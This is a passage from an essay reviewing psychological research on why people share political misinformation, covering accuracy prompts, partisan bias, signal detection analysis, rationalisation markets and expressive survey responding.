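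*On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* (2024) is a joint analysis of 21 experiments by teams that disagreed about whether prompts work on Republicans. Prompts improved Republicans' and conservatives' discernment in all 70 versions of the analysis. Half of those versions also showed a significant difference between the parties, and the single-headline question worked better on Democrats. Prompts may also work outside the United States. *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents* tested them on COVID-19 headlines, and a prompt reduced the sharing of false claims by 9.4%.

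Accuracy prompts seem less effective than other interventions. In *Toward a mechanistic understanding of false news sharing*, Gollwitzer, Tump and colleagues (2026) compared four interventions and found that warning labels and media literacy tips substantially improved what people shared. Reminders of social norms had a modest effect, and accuracy prompts had only a subtle one. In an earlier version, *A Unified Framework for Understanding and Intervening on False News Sharing*, accuracy prompts ranked last.

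Gollwitzer and colleagues used a drift-diffusion model to work out why the interventions differ. In this kind of model, a person starts out leaning towards sharing or not sharing, then takes in evidence until there is enough to decide. Warning labels changed the initial leaning, while literacy tips acted later, helping people process the content and making them more cautious before they decided.

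A warning label, unlike a prompt, tells people which post to distrust. If inattention were the whole problem, that information should add little. The advantage of labels therefore suggests that many people also lack knowledge, although labels might work partly by making it embarrassing to share the post. A bigger comparison, *Combating misinformation*, tested nine interventions on 33,233 Americans and found that a wide variety of them improved discernment, including in decisions about sharing. So many different approaches would be unlikely to work if false sharing had a single cause.

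### How much prompts change on Facebook and Twitter

Survey participants know that someone is studying them, and saying that they would share a headline has no consequences for them. Pennycook and colleagues therefore tested a prompt on 5,379 Twitter users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-wing sites that fact-checkers consider very untrustworthy. The researchers set up accounts with names like "CookingBot", followed people who had retweeted these sites, and sent those who followed back a private message asking how accurate a non-political headline was. Each user got the message on a randomly chosen day, so the researchers could compare people who had just received it with people who had not yet received it.

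Over the next 24 hours, users who had received the message linked to slightly better news sites. Their average had been 0.34 on a scale where Infowars scores 0.02, Fox News 0.39 and the *New York Times* 0.93. The message raised it by about 2%, or by about 5% if we count only days on which a user would have posted such links. The improvement came from retweets without comment, not from posts users had written themselves. The inattention account predicts this, because writing a comment already takes some thought.

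These results warrant some caution. The researchers realised afterwards that none of the analyses they had registered in advance would give valid conclusions, so they reported 192 alternatives, 82% of which showed a significant improvement. They also scored websites rather than individual stories.

*Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin and Pennycook, 2024) describes two much larger trials. In early 2023, researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook, ran one on 33 million American users. Over three weeks, some of them saw accuracy prompts in place of about three ordinary advertisements each. The main result concerns users who had shared misinformation in the week before the trial. In the hour after the first prompt, the proportion of them who shared misinformation was 2.6% lower, in relative terms, than in the control group. The researchers detected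 no difference over the full three weeks.

The Twitter trial used far more prompts, about three a day for at least eight days. It used 50 different videos so that people wouldn't start ignoring them. In three experiments on active users who had recently shared low-quality content, those assigned to see the prompts shared 3.7% less of it. Only 60% of those assigned saw a prompt, and the estimated reduction among those who did was 6.3%. The effect did not fade during the campaign.

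A fourth experiment, on users who hadn't shared such content recently, found no effect. When Lin and Pennycook pooled all four experiments, the overall result was no longer significant. They argue that a prompt can't prevent sharing that wasn't going to happen. That's a fair reason to look at active sharers separately, but the 3.7% then applies only to them.

Two other field studies show how easily such trials can mislead. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behavior* covers two advertising campaigns aimed at 967,640 users of X, formerly Twitter. The advertisements showed a video that teaches people to recognise emotional manipulation, rather than an accuracy prompt. The researchers found no meaningful change in what people shared, and suspect that X's imprecise targeting of advertisements made the data less reliable. They also found that measuring over one hour, six hours or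 24 hours could produce opposite results, each statistically significant. The Facebook result also covers a single hour, but it is less likely to be noise because the study had 33 million users.

If inattention causes half of false sharing, prompts may stop only 3% to 10% of it because most prompts don't get most people to think. A prompt that works on one in five inattentive sharers would reduce false sharing by a tenth, and an advertisement that people scroll past would work on fewer of them. But inattention might instead cause only a tenth of false sharing, with prompts preventing nearly all of that tenth. We can't tell from the trials which explanation is closer to the truth, because they measure only the combined effect of how much false sharing inattention causes and how well prompts counter it.

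In *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (2026), Lin suggests that prompts could be much more effective if they reached more people for longer. An AI system that asked about a particular post just as someone was about to share it would be harder to miss than an advertisement, and closer to the experiment in which people rated every headline. But users might learn to click past it. Pennycook and Rand say researchers still need to find out how long prompts keep working and how quickly people get used to them. Pennycook and Rand also don't know whether prompts work on the small group who share enormous amounts of misinformation, because they can't tell whether any of those people took their surveys.

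### Habit and indifference

Heavy sharers may be acting out of habit rather than making a decision that a prompt could influence. In *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased*, Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023) argue that likes and other rewards train people to share whatever attracts attention, and that once the habit has formed, cues on the platform are enough to trigger it.

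Habit is easy to confuse with inattention because both lead people to share without thinking about accuracy. But the inattentive sharer still chooses to share a story, perhaps because it helps her party or makes her laugh, without considering whether it is true. The habitual sharer isn't weighing anything, so the utility equation doesn't describe what he does. Reminding him about accuracy might not help unless it also interrupts the habit, and changing what the platform rewards would be more promising. Madrid (2023), writing for the University of Southern California, where the research began, reports that the most habitual 15% of sharers spread about 30% to 40% of the false news in the studies.

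In one of these studies, 839 participants decided whether to share 16 headlines, and half of them first rated the accuracy of all the headlines. Ceylan and colleagues concluded that considering accuracy does not deter habitual sharers. If so, accuracy prompts would not work on some of the people whose sharing matters most.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Transparent Replications' *Report #12*, a 2025 evaluation by a project that checks published psychology, points out a mistake in the reasoning. The original study found that rating accuracy first improved discernment on average, and found no sign that the improvement depended on how habitual a sharer was. The result would have looked the same if every participant had improved by the same large amount. In that case, the prompt would have helped strongly habitual sharers, though they would still have been less discerning than everyone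 else.

Transparent Replications also found problems with the data. One of the four questions about sharing habits mistakenly asked about reading news instead of sharing it. The paper also compared "strong" habitual sharers with "weak" ones, but it set the weak score below the scale's minimum, so nobody could have been in the weak group. The evaluators saw no point in repeating the study because it wasn't clear what a repeat should test. Ceylan and colleagues dispute how serious many of these problems are. Habitual sharing may still be common, but this study doesn't show that habitual sharers are immune to prompts.

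An indifferent sharer doesn't care about accuracy at all, so β_F is zero and noticing that a post is false doesn't affect whether she shares it. We can tell her from an inattentive sharer by pointing out the falsehood and seeing what she does. Amy Kremer left up her picture of the girl with the puppy after other users told her it wasn't real.

But some people who share doubtful information do care whether it's true. *No one is immune to misinformation* surveyed subscribers to a fact-checking newsletter, who presumably think about accuracy more than most people, and found that 24% were willing to share possible misinformation. When the researchers asked people why they had shared information they were unsure of, about 37% said it seemed interesting and 12% said it was entertaining. Another 38% had wanted a second opinion on whether it was true, which an accurate chatbot could have given them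 before they posted.

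## Sharing out of loyalty to a group

Party and accuracy are separate terms in the utility equation, so a post that suits someone's party appeals to her more but doesn't seem any truer to her. Among real partisans, party loyalty may also affect what they believe. Loyalty to the Republicans might lead someone to believe the caravan story and share it sincerely, or it might make her want to share it whether or not she believes it.

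The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, includes a model in which partisanship can affect sharing by two routes. It can change what people believe, which then changes what they share, or it can change what they share directly. People who share an item because it favours their own group or harms a rival one have an identity motive, which belongs to the direct route. The pessimist's argument depends on the direct route being common, because a partisan who sincerely believes the caravan story is making a mistake that a truthful AI could correct, however stubbornly she defends it.

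### Telling bias from poor judgment

Someone who shares many false stories may be bad at spotting falsehoods, or she may hold stories that help her side to a lower standard. Psychologists separate these possibilities with signal detection theory, a way of analysing yes-or-no decisions made under uncertainty. They assume that true headlines seem more plausible on average, though some false headlines seem more plausible than some true ones. They also assume that a person shares a headline when it seems plausible enough to pass her threshold.

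Suppose Anna and Ben see many headlines, half of them true. Some are concordant, meaning they favour the reader's political side, and the rest are discordant.

| | True headlines shared | False headlines shared | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, concordant | 84% | 50% | 1 | −0.5 |
| Anna, discordant | 50% | 16% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ben, all headlines | 60% | 50% | 0.25 | −0.13 |

Anna and Ben both share half of the false headlines that favour their own side. The last two columns show that they do so for different reasons. If *t* is the fraction of true headlines that a person shares and *f* the fraction of false ones, then:

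- d′ = z(t) − z(f)
- c = −½ [z(t) + z(f)]

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. d′ measures how well someone separates true headlines from false ones, and c measures how high their threshold is. Ben can barely tell true headlines from false ones. Anna separates them equally well whether they are concordant or discordant, but she has a lower threshold for concordant headlines.

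Researchers can't tell what Anna believes from her low threshold for sharing alone, so they also have to ask her which headlines are accurate. If she calls 84% of the true concordant headlines and 50% of the false ones accurate, her sharing matches her beliefs, and partisanship has probably biased those beliefs. If she calls 50% of true headlines and 16% of false ones accurate whichever side they favour, she judges both sides' headlines alike but shares her own side's more freely.

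Most people probably share falsehoods partly out of biased belief and partly out of loyalty to their group. In the caravan experiment, party affected sharing about twice as much as it affected accuracy judgments. Biased belief could therefore explain roughly half of the effect on sharing, and identity motives, inattention or both could explain the rest.

Older people share more political misinformation than younger people, but they don't seem to be easier to fool. *The age of misinformation* (Ramos and Van Boven, 2026) used signal detection theory to study 697 people in Brazil and 1,716 in the United States around the countries' 2022 elections. Age did not reliably predict how well people told true from false, either when they judged accuracy or when they decided what to share. Older people were more partisan in both tasks, and differences in income, education, or the tendency to trust intuition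 over reflection didn't explain this.

The consensus statement reports that people over 65 are better than younger adults at telling true headlines from false ones, so lessons in spotting fakes may do little to close the gap in sharing between old and young. But the partisan bias that Ramos and Van Boven found also affected accuracy judgments, so much of older people's extra sharing could be sincere. The supersharers of 2020, who were 58 on average, may have believed much of what they posted.

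### How much party matters to belief

*Troubling study shows "politics can trump truth" to a surprising degree* (Dolan, 2024) describes a Stanford University team's attempt to measure the effects of party and truth on the same scale. In early 2020, Michael Schwalbe and three colleagues showed each of 1,808 Americans eight headlines about Donald Trump, half of them flattering and half of them real, along with eight unrelated headlines. The researchers invented the false headlines, which ranged from believable stories to one in which Trump went to a Halloween event dressed as the Pope.

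How true a headline seemed to participants depended 1.4 to 2.2 times as much on whether it suited their view of Trump as on whether it was true. Participants were also more inclined to reject true stories that went against their politics than to accept false ones that agreed with them. The bias was strongest in people who thought their own side was more objective than the other. They seem to have been sincere, since they thought they were the ones looking at the evidence fairly.

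In the caravan experiment, by contrast, truth affected accuracy judgments more than five times as much as party did. The choice of headlines could explain much of the difference between the two studies. A participant who reads a believable story that a researcher has just made up can judge it by little except whether it sounds like Trump, and her opinion of Trump affects that judgment. Many widely shared hoaxes are easier to recognise. The Stanford ratio therefore describes one set of headlines about one unusually divisive man, and a different set could reverse it.

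People also sometimes have good reason to find concordant stories more believable. Someone with good grounds for thinking a politician dishonest should be quicker to believe a new report that he lied. Signal detection theory can show that she has a lower threshold for believing such reports, but not whether that lower threshold is justified.

### Hostility and fake news on Twitter

In *Partisan Polarization Is the Primary Psychological Motivation behind Political Fake News Sharing*, Osmundsen, Bor and colleagues (2021) looked at what people had shared, rather than asking them in a survey experiment what they would share. They wanted to know whether people who share fake news are ignorant and lazy, want to disrupt society, or want to attack the other party. They surveyed more than 2,300 American Twitter users, matched the answers to the links these users had posted, and analysed the tone of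 more than 500,000 news headlines.

The results contradicted the first explanation, gave some support to the second and gave strong support to the third. People who said they hated their political opponents were the most likely to share fake news, and they picked stories useful for attacking those opponents. The Brookings article that blames partisanship more than ignorance is based on this study.

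Osmundsen and colleagues did not, however, establish whether users believed the stories. Someone who hates Democrats may share a false story to hurt them, but is also more likely to believe it and may see more such stories. According to Brookings, fake news made up a tiny part of the news reaching users connected mostly to Democrats, and a substantially larger part of the news reaching those who mostly followed pro-Republican accounts. In an interview for PsyPost's *New study suggests that people share fake news on Twitter to hurt* (2021), the researchers said they were "reluctant to make strong causal claims" from correlations.

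Hostile partisans had the same motives when they shared stories from credible outlets. A later analysis of 1,308 of these users found that they had posted an average of 17 links to real news sites and 0.39 to sites known for false stories. Partisans who want to attack their opponents may not care much whether a story is true, but they evidently find plenty of material in ordinary news.

### Playing to a like-minded audience

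That later analysis is Marie and Petersen's *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media* (2025). They suspected that partisans share stories that fit their politics partly to please their followers. Users who thought their followers agreed with them did post more links of this kind to real news sites. For false news sites, the pattern was unclear and could reverse with a different list of sites or statistical model.

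Marie and Petersen then ran an experiment on 1,735 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans. Participants imagined belonging to a Facebook group for one of their hobbies, whose members were either strongly Democratic or strongly Republican. The members could be mean to people who disagreed with them but praised those who said what they wanted to hear. Participants were more willing to share concordant stories with their own party's group than with the other party's. The difference was about a third of a standard deviation for true stories and a quarter for false ones. There was no such difference for neutral stories about science and technology.

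A third study repeated the experiment with 1,637 people, who chose between "would potentially share" and "would never share". A friendly audience raised willingness to share by 17 percentage points for true concordant stories that didn't attack anyone, but by only 6 points for false ones that attacked the other party.

The description of the audience gave participants no new evidence about the stories, so the change in sharing probably came from something other than belief. The Twitter correlations can't show that much. But a sincere believer could produce the same result. She might post the caravan story among friends but not among Democrats who would insult her, just as someone who knew it was false might post it among friends for the praise. Marie and Petersen say that their data can't distinguish these people because they didn't measure whether participants believed the stories. They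 assume by default that people who share false news find it true or at least plausible enough.

Participants' own explanations fit that assumption. They said they cared most about whether a story was true, whether it fit their moral convictions and whether the group could help check it. On average they leaned towards disagreeing that they would share a story to be liked or to rouse the group to action, though being liked mattered more to them when the group was friendly. People may not notice such motives in themselves, or may not want to admit them. The experiment may also have exaggerated the effect of an audience, because its instructions came close to telling participants which posts would win approval.

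Real audiences can punish people for not sharing a post as well as for sharing the wrong one. Marie and Petersen cite a study of Twitter in 2020 in which users who reshared hyper-partisan posts from like-minded followers kept up their ties with those followers better than users who didn't. A user could therefore have a reason to share a story she privately doubts, even if she doesn't want to hurt anyone.

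### Making people like the other party more

If hostility causes people to share false news, reducing it should reduce the sharing. *Reducing affective polarization does not affect false news sharing or truth discernment* (Anderson, Byles and colleagues, 2026) tested this. Affective polarization is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one.

Calianos, Seo and colleagues describe the experiment in a preprint of the same paper. In May 2021, 785 Americans who shared political content on Facebook or Twitter played two rounds of a game. In each round, another player, supposedly from the opposing party but actually invented by the researchers, decided how much money to give the participant. Half of the participants received $8 each time and half received nothing, and in both cases the other player cited the participant's party as a reason. Some participants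 then judged the accuracy of one headline, as in the accuracy-prompt experiments. Finally, all participants said how likely they were to share true and false political headlines.

The generous opponent narrowed the gap in feelings by about 5 points, or 0.15 standard deviations, but did not reduce the sharing of false news. Participants who had met the generous opponent were 0.12 points more willing to share false headlines on a six-point scale, though the 95% confidence interval, from −0.05 to 0.28, includes zero.

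The interval suggests that the game reduced false sharing only slightly, if at all, but the game also barely changed people's feelings. If the effect grows in proportion to the change in feelings, reducing polarization by a full standard deviation could still lower willingness to share false headlines by about a third of a point, which would be worthwhile. In an earlier study, the same game changed feelings two to three times as much, so a stronger test is possible.

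Even a stronger test would only address whether people share falsehoods because they currently dislike the other party. People can also share falsehoods out of loyalty without that dislike. A woman might share the caravan story because her friends expect it of her, and playing an online game with a generous Democrat wouldn't change their expectations. She might also sincerely believe the story because it fits what she has heard for years. Calianos and colleagues found that party still mattered a great deal after the game. Participants who had met the generous opponent rated their willingness to share false headlines 0.8 points higher when the headlines matched their politics. The gap was 1.0 points for those who had met the stingy opponent, and the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant.

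The experiment is therefore evidence against Osmundsen and colleagues' conclusion, based on correlations, that partisans share such news mainly out of hostility. It doesn't rule out other versions of the identity account, and it only weakly supports the inattention account. Judging one headline improved sharing discernment by 0.14 points. The estimate was higher for strong partisans (0.18) than for weaker ones (0.08 to 0.09), but the difference was not statistically significant. These results fit the view that partisans still care about accuracy. However, the overall improvement was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, and it disappeared when they included people who don't share political news.

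### A market for rationalisations

These studies treat the partisan as someone who reacts to whatever stories happen to reach her. The philosopher Daniel Williams, whom Matthews quotes on language models and experts, argues that her wishes also help to determine which stories exist. Williams (2022), in *The marketplace of rationalizations*, builds his argument from four premises:

1. People want to hold some beliefs for reasons that have nothing to do with whether they are true. For example, a belief may flatter their group or show that they are loyal to it.
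2. People can't believe something just because they want to. They need a rationalisation, which is information that seems to justify the belief.
3. Many people in the same group want the same beliefs.
4. People will pay for good rationalisations with money, attention or admiration.

Others will therefore compete to supply partisans with arguments. A partisan doesn't have to work out why the other party is dangerous, because newspapers, broadcasters and amateurs with YouTube channels do it for her. Their success depends on how convincing their arguments are and how much their audience trusts them. Williams compares them to defence lawyers, who start from the conclusion that their client is innocent and look for the best case for it.

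In this market, a story can't serve as a rationalisation for someone who knows it's false, so Williams's customers are sincere. A customer who shares the caravan story believes it, or at least hasn't examined it closely enough to stop believing it. But she may have got it from a supplier who knew it was false. Williams also accepts that some people look for justifications of beliefs they only pretend to hold, and that these people can be less careful about the quality of the justifications. He leaves them out of his argument for lack of space.

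The most obvious objection to the premise about wanting beliefs is that Republicans may watch Fox News because they trust it, just as anyone prefers a source that has seemed reliable before. Williams replies that partisans will give up money to avoid hearing the other side's arguments, which is hard to explain if they only want the truth. He also points out that Republican voters largely accepted their party's new positions on trade and foreign policy under Trump. Right-wing media kept supplying reasons to fear the Democrats throughout, so the belief their audience wanted to protect seems to be that Democrats are dangerous.

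Another objection is that the media create the demand they appear to serve. Williams agrees that partisan outlets inflame partisanship and profit from it. But he cites research showing that the slant of American newspapers follows their readers' politics rather than their owners'. He also notes that partisan media bias is much weaker in countries where voters are less divided. This is reasonable evidence that demand matters, although we can't tell from it how much demand would remain if the outlets had never existed.

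People who only pretend to share their group's beliefs raise a harder problem. Williams thinks people often come to believe what their group believes because pretending takes effort and risks exposure. That may be true of a churchgoer who has to discuss her faith every week, but reposting takes almost no effort, and anyone who is caught can say it was only a retweet. So people on social media may be able to show loyalty without acquiring the belief, in which case they don't need convincing rationalisations. Sometimes an absurd claim may even show loyalty better than a plausible one.

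Williams calls the whole account speculative and says that others still need to turn it into a mathematical model. It's also hard to test, because an article that informs one reader may give another an excuse to keep believing what they want to believe. Researchers would have to know why each person read it.

### When one supplier declines to supply falsehoods

Suppose a popular chatbot won't give users false justifications. A man who wants to believe that migrants are dangerous asks it about the caravan story, and it tells him that no such arrests took place. On Williams's account, his wish to believe is as strong as before, and others can supply the justification. Starting a blog or a channel costs almost nothing. Williams says he would switch to the *New York Times* if the *Guardian* doubled its subscription fee, and the man could switch just as easily to a partisan website or a chatbot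 that does give false justifications.

He might not have to leave. Williams argues that rationalisations are usually accurate, because a skilled supplier can select and frame true facts to support almost any conclusion. Newspapers with mostly Democratic readers cover Republican scandals more, and newspapers with mostly Republican readers do the reverse, without inventing anything. If the man asks the chatbot for crimes that migrants have committed, it can give him a list of real ones. He would then share fewer falsehoods but believe much the same thing about migrants. Whether this improves public epistemics depends on how misleading the list is, which a rule against stating falsehoods doesn't determine.

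Correcting him may also leave his loyalties unchanged. Williams cites an experiment in which partisans accepted a fact-check of a claim that favoured their party but supported the party as much as before. The participants did give up the false claim and might not have passed it on afterwards, so the result is weak evidence for the pessimist's view that corrections are pointless.

The effect could be larger if many partisans trust the chatbot. People can't use a story they know is false to justify anything, so a trusted correction would make the caravan story useless to everyone who accepts the correction, including people who heard the story from another supplier. Suppliers of false stories would have a strong reason to attack the chatbot's reputation. Williams describes how right-wing media had already attacked other institutions this way, as when the radio host Rush Limbaugh called government,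 academia, science and the media "the Four Corners of Deceit". Users who came to distrust the chatbot's politics might still keep it for other work, such as writing emails and helping with tax returns. A partisan rival would have to do that work too in order to replace the chatbot, whereas a newspaper's rival only has to supply news.

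## Expressive claims that are not beliefs

A football fan who shouts that his fourth-division club is the best team in the world doesn't believe it, and nobody in the stadium thinks he is lying. He is making an expressive claim, which displays an attitude and isn't meant to inform anyone. Political claims can work the same way. Someone who posts the caravan story may mean little more than "I don't want these people here", and her friends may take it that way.

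Expressive claims differ from lies, which the speaker wants the audience to believe, and from jokes. A joker doesn't want to be believed and will usually explain the joke if someone takes it literally, but a person who makes an expressive claim may insist that it is true, because backing down would spoil the display. Expressive claims also differ from motivated beliefs, which people hold sincerely even though they adopted them because it suited them. All of these can produce the same post, and a stranger who reads it may believe it.

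Survey researchers have studied a closely related behaviour called expressive responding, in which people show support for their side by giving answers they don't believe. Malka and Adelman, in *Expressive Survey Responding*, stress that the answer has to be insincere as well as expressive. People can enjoy how a belief reflects on them and still sincerely hold it.

### A bet on the caravan story

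Suppose Carla and Dan both post the caravan story, and a researcher offers each of them a choice of two free tickets. One ticket pays $100 if the arrests took place, and the other pays $100 if they didn't. Carla takes the "true" ticket and Dan takes the "false" one. Their posts were identical, but only Carla seems to have believed hers.

The offer works by making insincerity expensive. Let *p* be the chance that Dan gives the story of being true, *M* the prize, and *e* what it is worth to him, in dollars, to stick up for his side. He takes the "true" ticket if

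*p* × *M* + *e* > (1 − *p*) × *M*, or equivalently *e* > (1 − 2*p*) × *M*.

If Dan gives the story a 10% chance, he will take the "true" ticket only if he values loyalty at more than $80. But if the ticket is only an entry in a draw that one person in a thousand wins, the prize is worth 10 cents on average, and he only has to value loyalty at more than 8 cents. A small bet can therefore fail to reveal that someone like Dan doubts the story.

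Carla's choice is also less informative than it looks. She would take the "true" ticket whether she gave the story a 51% chance or a 99% chance, and she may have had no opinion until the offer made her think about it. Her choice also depends on who settles the bet, since someone who believes the story but expects the researcher to trust hostile newspapers might take the "false" ticket. Dan could collect his $100 and still keep posting the story.

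### The inauguration photographs

On Donald Trump's first full day as president in January 2017, his press secretary said that the inauguration had drawn the largest audience ever. Photographs showed that Barack Obama's crowd in 2009 had been much bigger. Schaffner and Luks (2017) surveyed 1,388 American adults over the next two days for *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration*. Half of them saw an unlabelled photograph of each crowd and had to say which showed more people. Fifteen per cent of Trump voters picked the visibly smaller crowd, against 2% of Clinton voters and 3% of non-voters.

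Anyone who looks at the photographs can see the answer, so no bet is necessary. The error rate among non-voters is a rough estimate of how many people choose the wrong photograph through carelessness. Subtracting it leaves about 12 of the 15 percentage points, which are hard to explain without loyalty to Trump.

The other half of the sample had to say which photograph came from which inauguration, and 41% of Trump voters got that wrong. Some of them may also have been showing support for Trump, but a Trump voter who had never seen the photographs could sincerely guess that the bigger crowd was his. That voter could not have used the other question to support Trump, because he would not have known which photograph to pick. So the 15% may understate how many Trump voters were willing to give a plainly false answer. Malka and Adelman report that the gap between Trump and Clinton voters was 9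 points among people without a college education and 25 points among those with one, perhaps because more of the second group had followed the controversy and recognised the photographs. Even so, a large majority of Trump voters answered that question correctly.

Schaffner and Luks had not registered their study in advance, so Ross and Levy (2023) repeated it in *Expressive responding in support of Donald Trump* and found the same result, but with a smaller effect. According to *Expressive responding* (Dolan, 2024), Ross and Levy surveyed 1,018 people in October 2019, when many Republicans may have forgotten the row or stopped caring about it. Strong Republicans chose the wrong photograph more often than people who leaned Republican. People who chose it were also more likely to agree that Obama is the Antichrist. They may use outlandish claims to show support, or some of them may just have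 been answering for fun.

### Belief in a stolen election

After Trump lost the 2020 election, many Republicans told pollsters that they believed his claim that fraud had caused his defeat. Some commentators suspected that these respondents didn't really believe it. *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie* (Graham and Yair, 2022) tested this suspicion in four surveys between November 2020 and September 2021.

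The researchers first tried simple appeals to honesty. Some participants read a request to ignore their feelings about the people involved and say what they believed to be true. Others read the same request, along with a statement that people sometimes choose answers they don't believe in order to say something good or bad about someone. Republicans' average endorsement of the fraud claim was 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, and neither appeal changed it by more than 0.02.

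Graham and Yair also ran a list experiment, which lets people reveal an opinion without stating it. Some participants saw four statements about the election, such as "I voted in the election", and said how many they agreed with. Others saw the same four statements plus a fifth, that Joe Biden won only because of fraud. If the second group's average count is 0.5 higher, about half of its members must agree with the fifth statement, though the researchers can't tell which ones. By this method, 52.7% of Republicans agreed that Biden won only because of fraud, compared with 55.0% when the researchers asked directly. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the margin of error was about ten points either way, so the list experiment could have missed a fair amount of insincerity.

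Bets on the fraud claim itself would have had Carla's problem of who settles them. Graham and Yair instead used predictions that Trump's supporters were making at the time. In November 2020, 26.6% of Republicans predicted that Trump would still be president the day after the inauguration. When the same people chose a ticket for a $100 draw, only 20.9% bet on him, so about a fifth of those who made the prediction seem not to have meant it. In July 2021, a rumour was circulating that Trump would return to office by the end of August. Among Republicans with no money at stake, 14.9% said he would, compared with 14.5% of those choosing a ticket for a $500 draw.

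These bets test a related belief, since someone can be sure that fraud decided the election without expecting Trump to return to the White House. The bets were also small. About 1,000 people took the first survey and 4,900 the second, so if each draw had one winner, the right ticket was worth about 10 cents, which Dan would happily have given up. But experiments comparing larger and smaller payments have found no convincing evidence that larger ones have more effect.

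Graham and Yair conclude that nearly everyone who endorsed the fraud claim believed it. About half of them said that Biden's win was "definitely" due to fraud, and the other half said only "probably". *Expressive Responding and Belief in 2020 Election Fraud* (2024), the published version, includes a third honesty appeal and reaches the same conclusion. Each method has a different obvious weakness, and the honesty appeals and the list experiment don't depend on money. It would be surprising if most people who endorsed the claim were pretending and these methods found almost no sign of it.

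The photograph study doesn't contradict this. Anyone could see which crowd was larger, so nearly everyone who picked the smaller one was either careless or insincere, but few people did. People could not check the fraud claim this way, and far more endorsed it, most of them sincerely.

### How much of partisan belief is show

Garrett, Bond and Nisbet (2025), in *Self-Reported Exposure and Beliefs About Misinformation Across a U.S. Presidential Election Cycle*, looked for insincere survey answers using rumours they had invented. In eight rounds of surveys during and after the 2020 campaign, participants said whether they had heard each rumour and whether they believed it. Some rumours attacked the participant's own side, and matching ones attacked the other side. People treated the two sets much alike, whereas someone answering to cheer for their party would be expected to claim belief in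 attacks on its opponents and reject attacks on its own politicians. Garrett and colleagues therefore conclude that expressive responding is fairly rare. Partisan bias did grow modestly around the election, with little difference between the parties.

But an invented rumour may be a poor way to show loyalty, because fellow partisans have not adopted it. The claim about the inauguration crowd came from the White House, and anyone following the news knew which answer supported Trump. So the method may miss the claims that partisans are most likely to endorse for show.

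In 44 American studies conducted over two decades with about 71,000 people, Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions differed on average by 19% of the answer scale. Techniques such as paying for correct answers and appealing for honesty reduced this gap by about a quarter, to about 14%. Payments reduced it by about a third, while list experiments made no detectable difference. The evidence of expressive responding was strong for questions about the economy, guns and immigration and weak for COVID-19, though researchers tended to use different techniques on different topics. Results can also vary within a topic. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which Democrats' and Republicans' different views of the economy after the 2024 election appeared to be sincere.

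The true proportion could be more than a quarter, because a small payment or a polite request won't make everyone honest. But some people who change their answers when paid for accuracy may not have been pretending. A woman asked about unemployment under a president she dislikes might think first of what a bad job he is doing and conclude that unemployment has risen. If she were offered money for the right answer, she might also remember how quickly her sister found work, and change her answer. Both answers would be honest, but the researchers would count the change as a fall in expressive responding. If partisans were mostly misreporting on purpose, strong partisans should do it more than weak ones, but the pooled data show little sign of that.

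A correction of this size would make little difference to the figures from the original caravan experiment. Participants there were about 10 points more likely to rate a headline "accurate" when it favoured their own party. If a quarter of that difference came from people giving answers they didn't believe, the correction would be two or three points. That is much smaller than the gap between what people called accurate and what they would share, and it would slightly widen that gap, since even fewer people would have believed the false headlines.

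### Weakly held beliefs

People who sincerely report a false belief may still not be convinced of it. Graham (2023), in *Measuring Misperceptions?*, asked people the same factual questions in two surveys. Those who were 100% certain of a correct answer in the first survey gave it a probability of about 95% on average in the second, compared with about 75% for those who had been 100% certain of a falsehood. The same happened with nonpolitical falsehoods, such as the claim that electrons are larger than atoms, so partisan display can't be the main reason.

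Graham thinks most of these people are guessing. Some guess blindly, while others make what he calls "miseducated" guesses, based on things they believe. For example, a man who thinks the media constantly make up stories about Trump may guess that a true story about him is false. He means what he says, but on another day he might remember something different and give the opposite answer. Graham places such beliefs between having no opinion and being firmly convinced.

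Republicans' answers about the stolen-election claim were unusually stable. On a scale where 1 means that fraud definitely decided the election and 0.5 means "not sure", those who had answered "definitely" averaged 0.91 in a second survey. Those who had answered "probably" averaged 0.63, so on the whole they still clearly leaned towards belief. Graham and Yair found that Republicans' answers about Trump's earlier claim that millions of people voted illegally in 2016 were much less stable. Those who had been completely confident in that claim averaged only 0.64 when researchers asked them again.

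Someone who half-believes the caravan story is not a knowing sharer, but she is not fully a believer either. She should be easier for an accurate chatbot to persuade than someone who is convinced. But persuading her may not stop her from sharing the story, because so weak a belief may have had little to do with why she wanted to share it.

Malka and Adelman make a similar objection to paying people for accuracy. When someone gives up a partisan answer for a few dollars, they think it more likely that the person will go on acting on the loyalty behind that answer, whereas researchers tend to assume that the paid answer shows what the person really thinks and will act on. In experiments by Bullock and colleagues, which they cite, people's unpaid answers to factual questions were more closely related to how they voted than their paid answers were. They also cite an experiment by Robbett and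 Matthews, who paid everyone for correct answers to political questions. When each person's own answer decided the payment, the gap between the parties was about 5 points. When people voted on the answer and got paid only if the majority was right, the gap rose to about 13 points. A single vote seldom decides the result, so voting for the partisan answer was unlikely to change anyone's payment.

Sharing a post is much more like casting one of those votes than like answering a survey for money. It takes almost no effort, one more share rarely changes anything, and friends may approve. Unpaid survey answers may therefore be a better guide to what people will share, even where they are a worse guide to what people believe. This supports the pessimist's view, but only for the minority who don't mean their answers, because Malka and Adelman also think insincerity on divisive questions is limited.

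### From survey answers to posts

Surveys of this kind are indirect evidence about sharing. Graham and Yair asked people what they believed, without requiring them to share anything. CCPP's announcement of the study with invented rumours, *Do People Really Believe the Election Falsehoods They Share?*, concludes that they do, but the study measured what people said they had heard and believed, not what they had shared.

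People may be less sincere when they share posts than when they answer surveys. Survey answers are usually private, so people can't use them to impress friends. People can also share a false story without saying that it is true. In the self-certification experiment, participants were willing to share more posts than they would mark as true, so someone who would never give a false answer in a survey might still repost a false headline. But unlike a survey answer, a public post can also damage a person's reputation.

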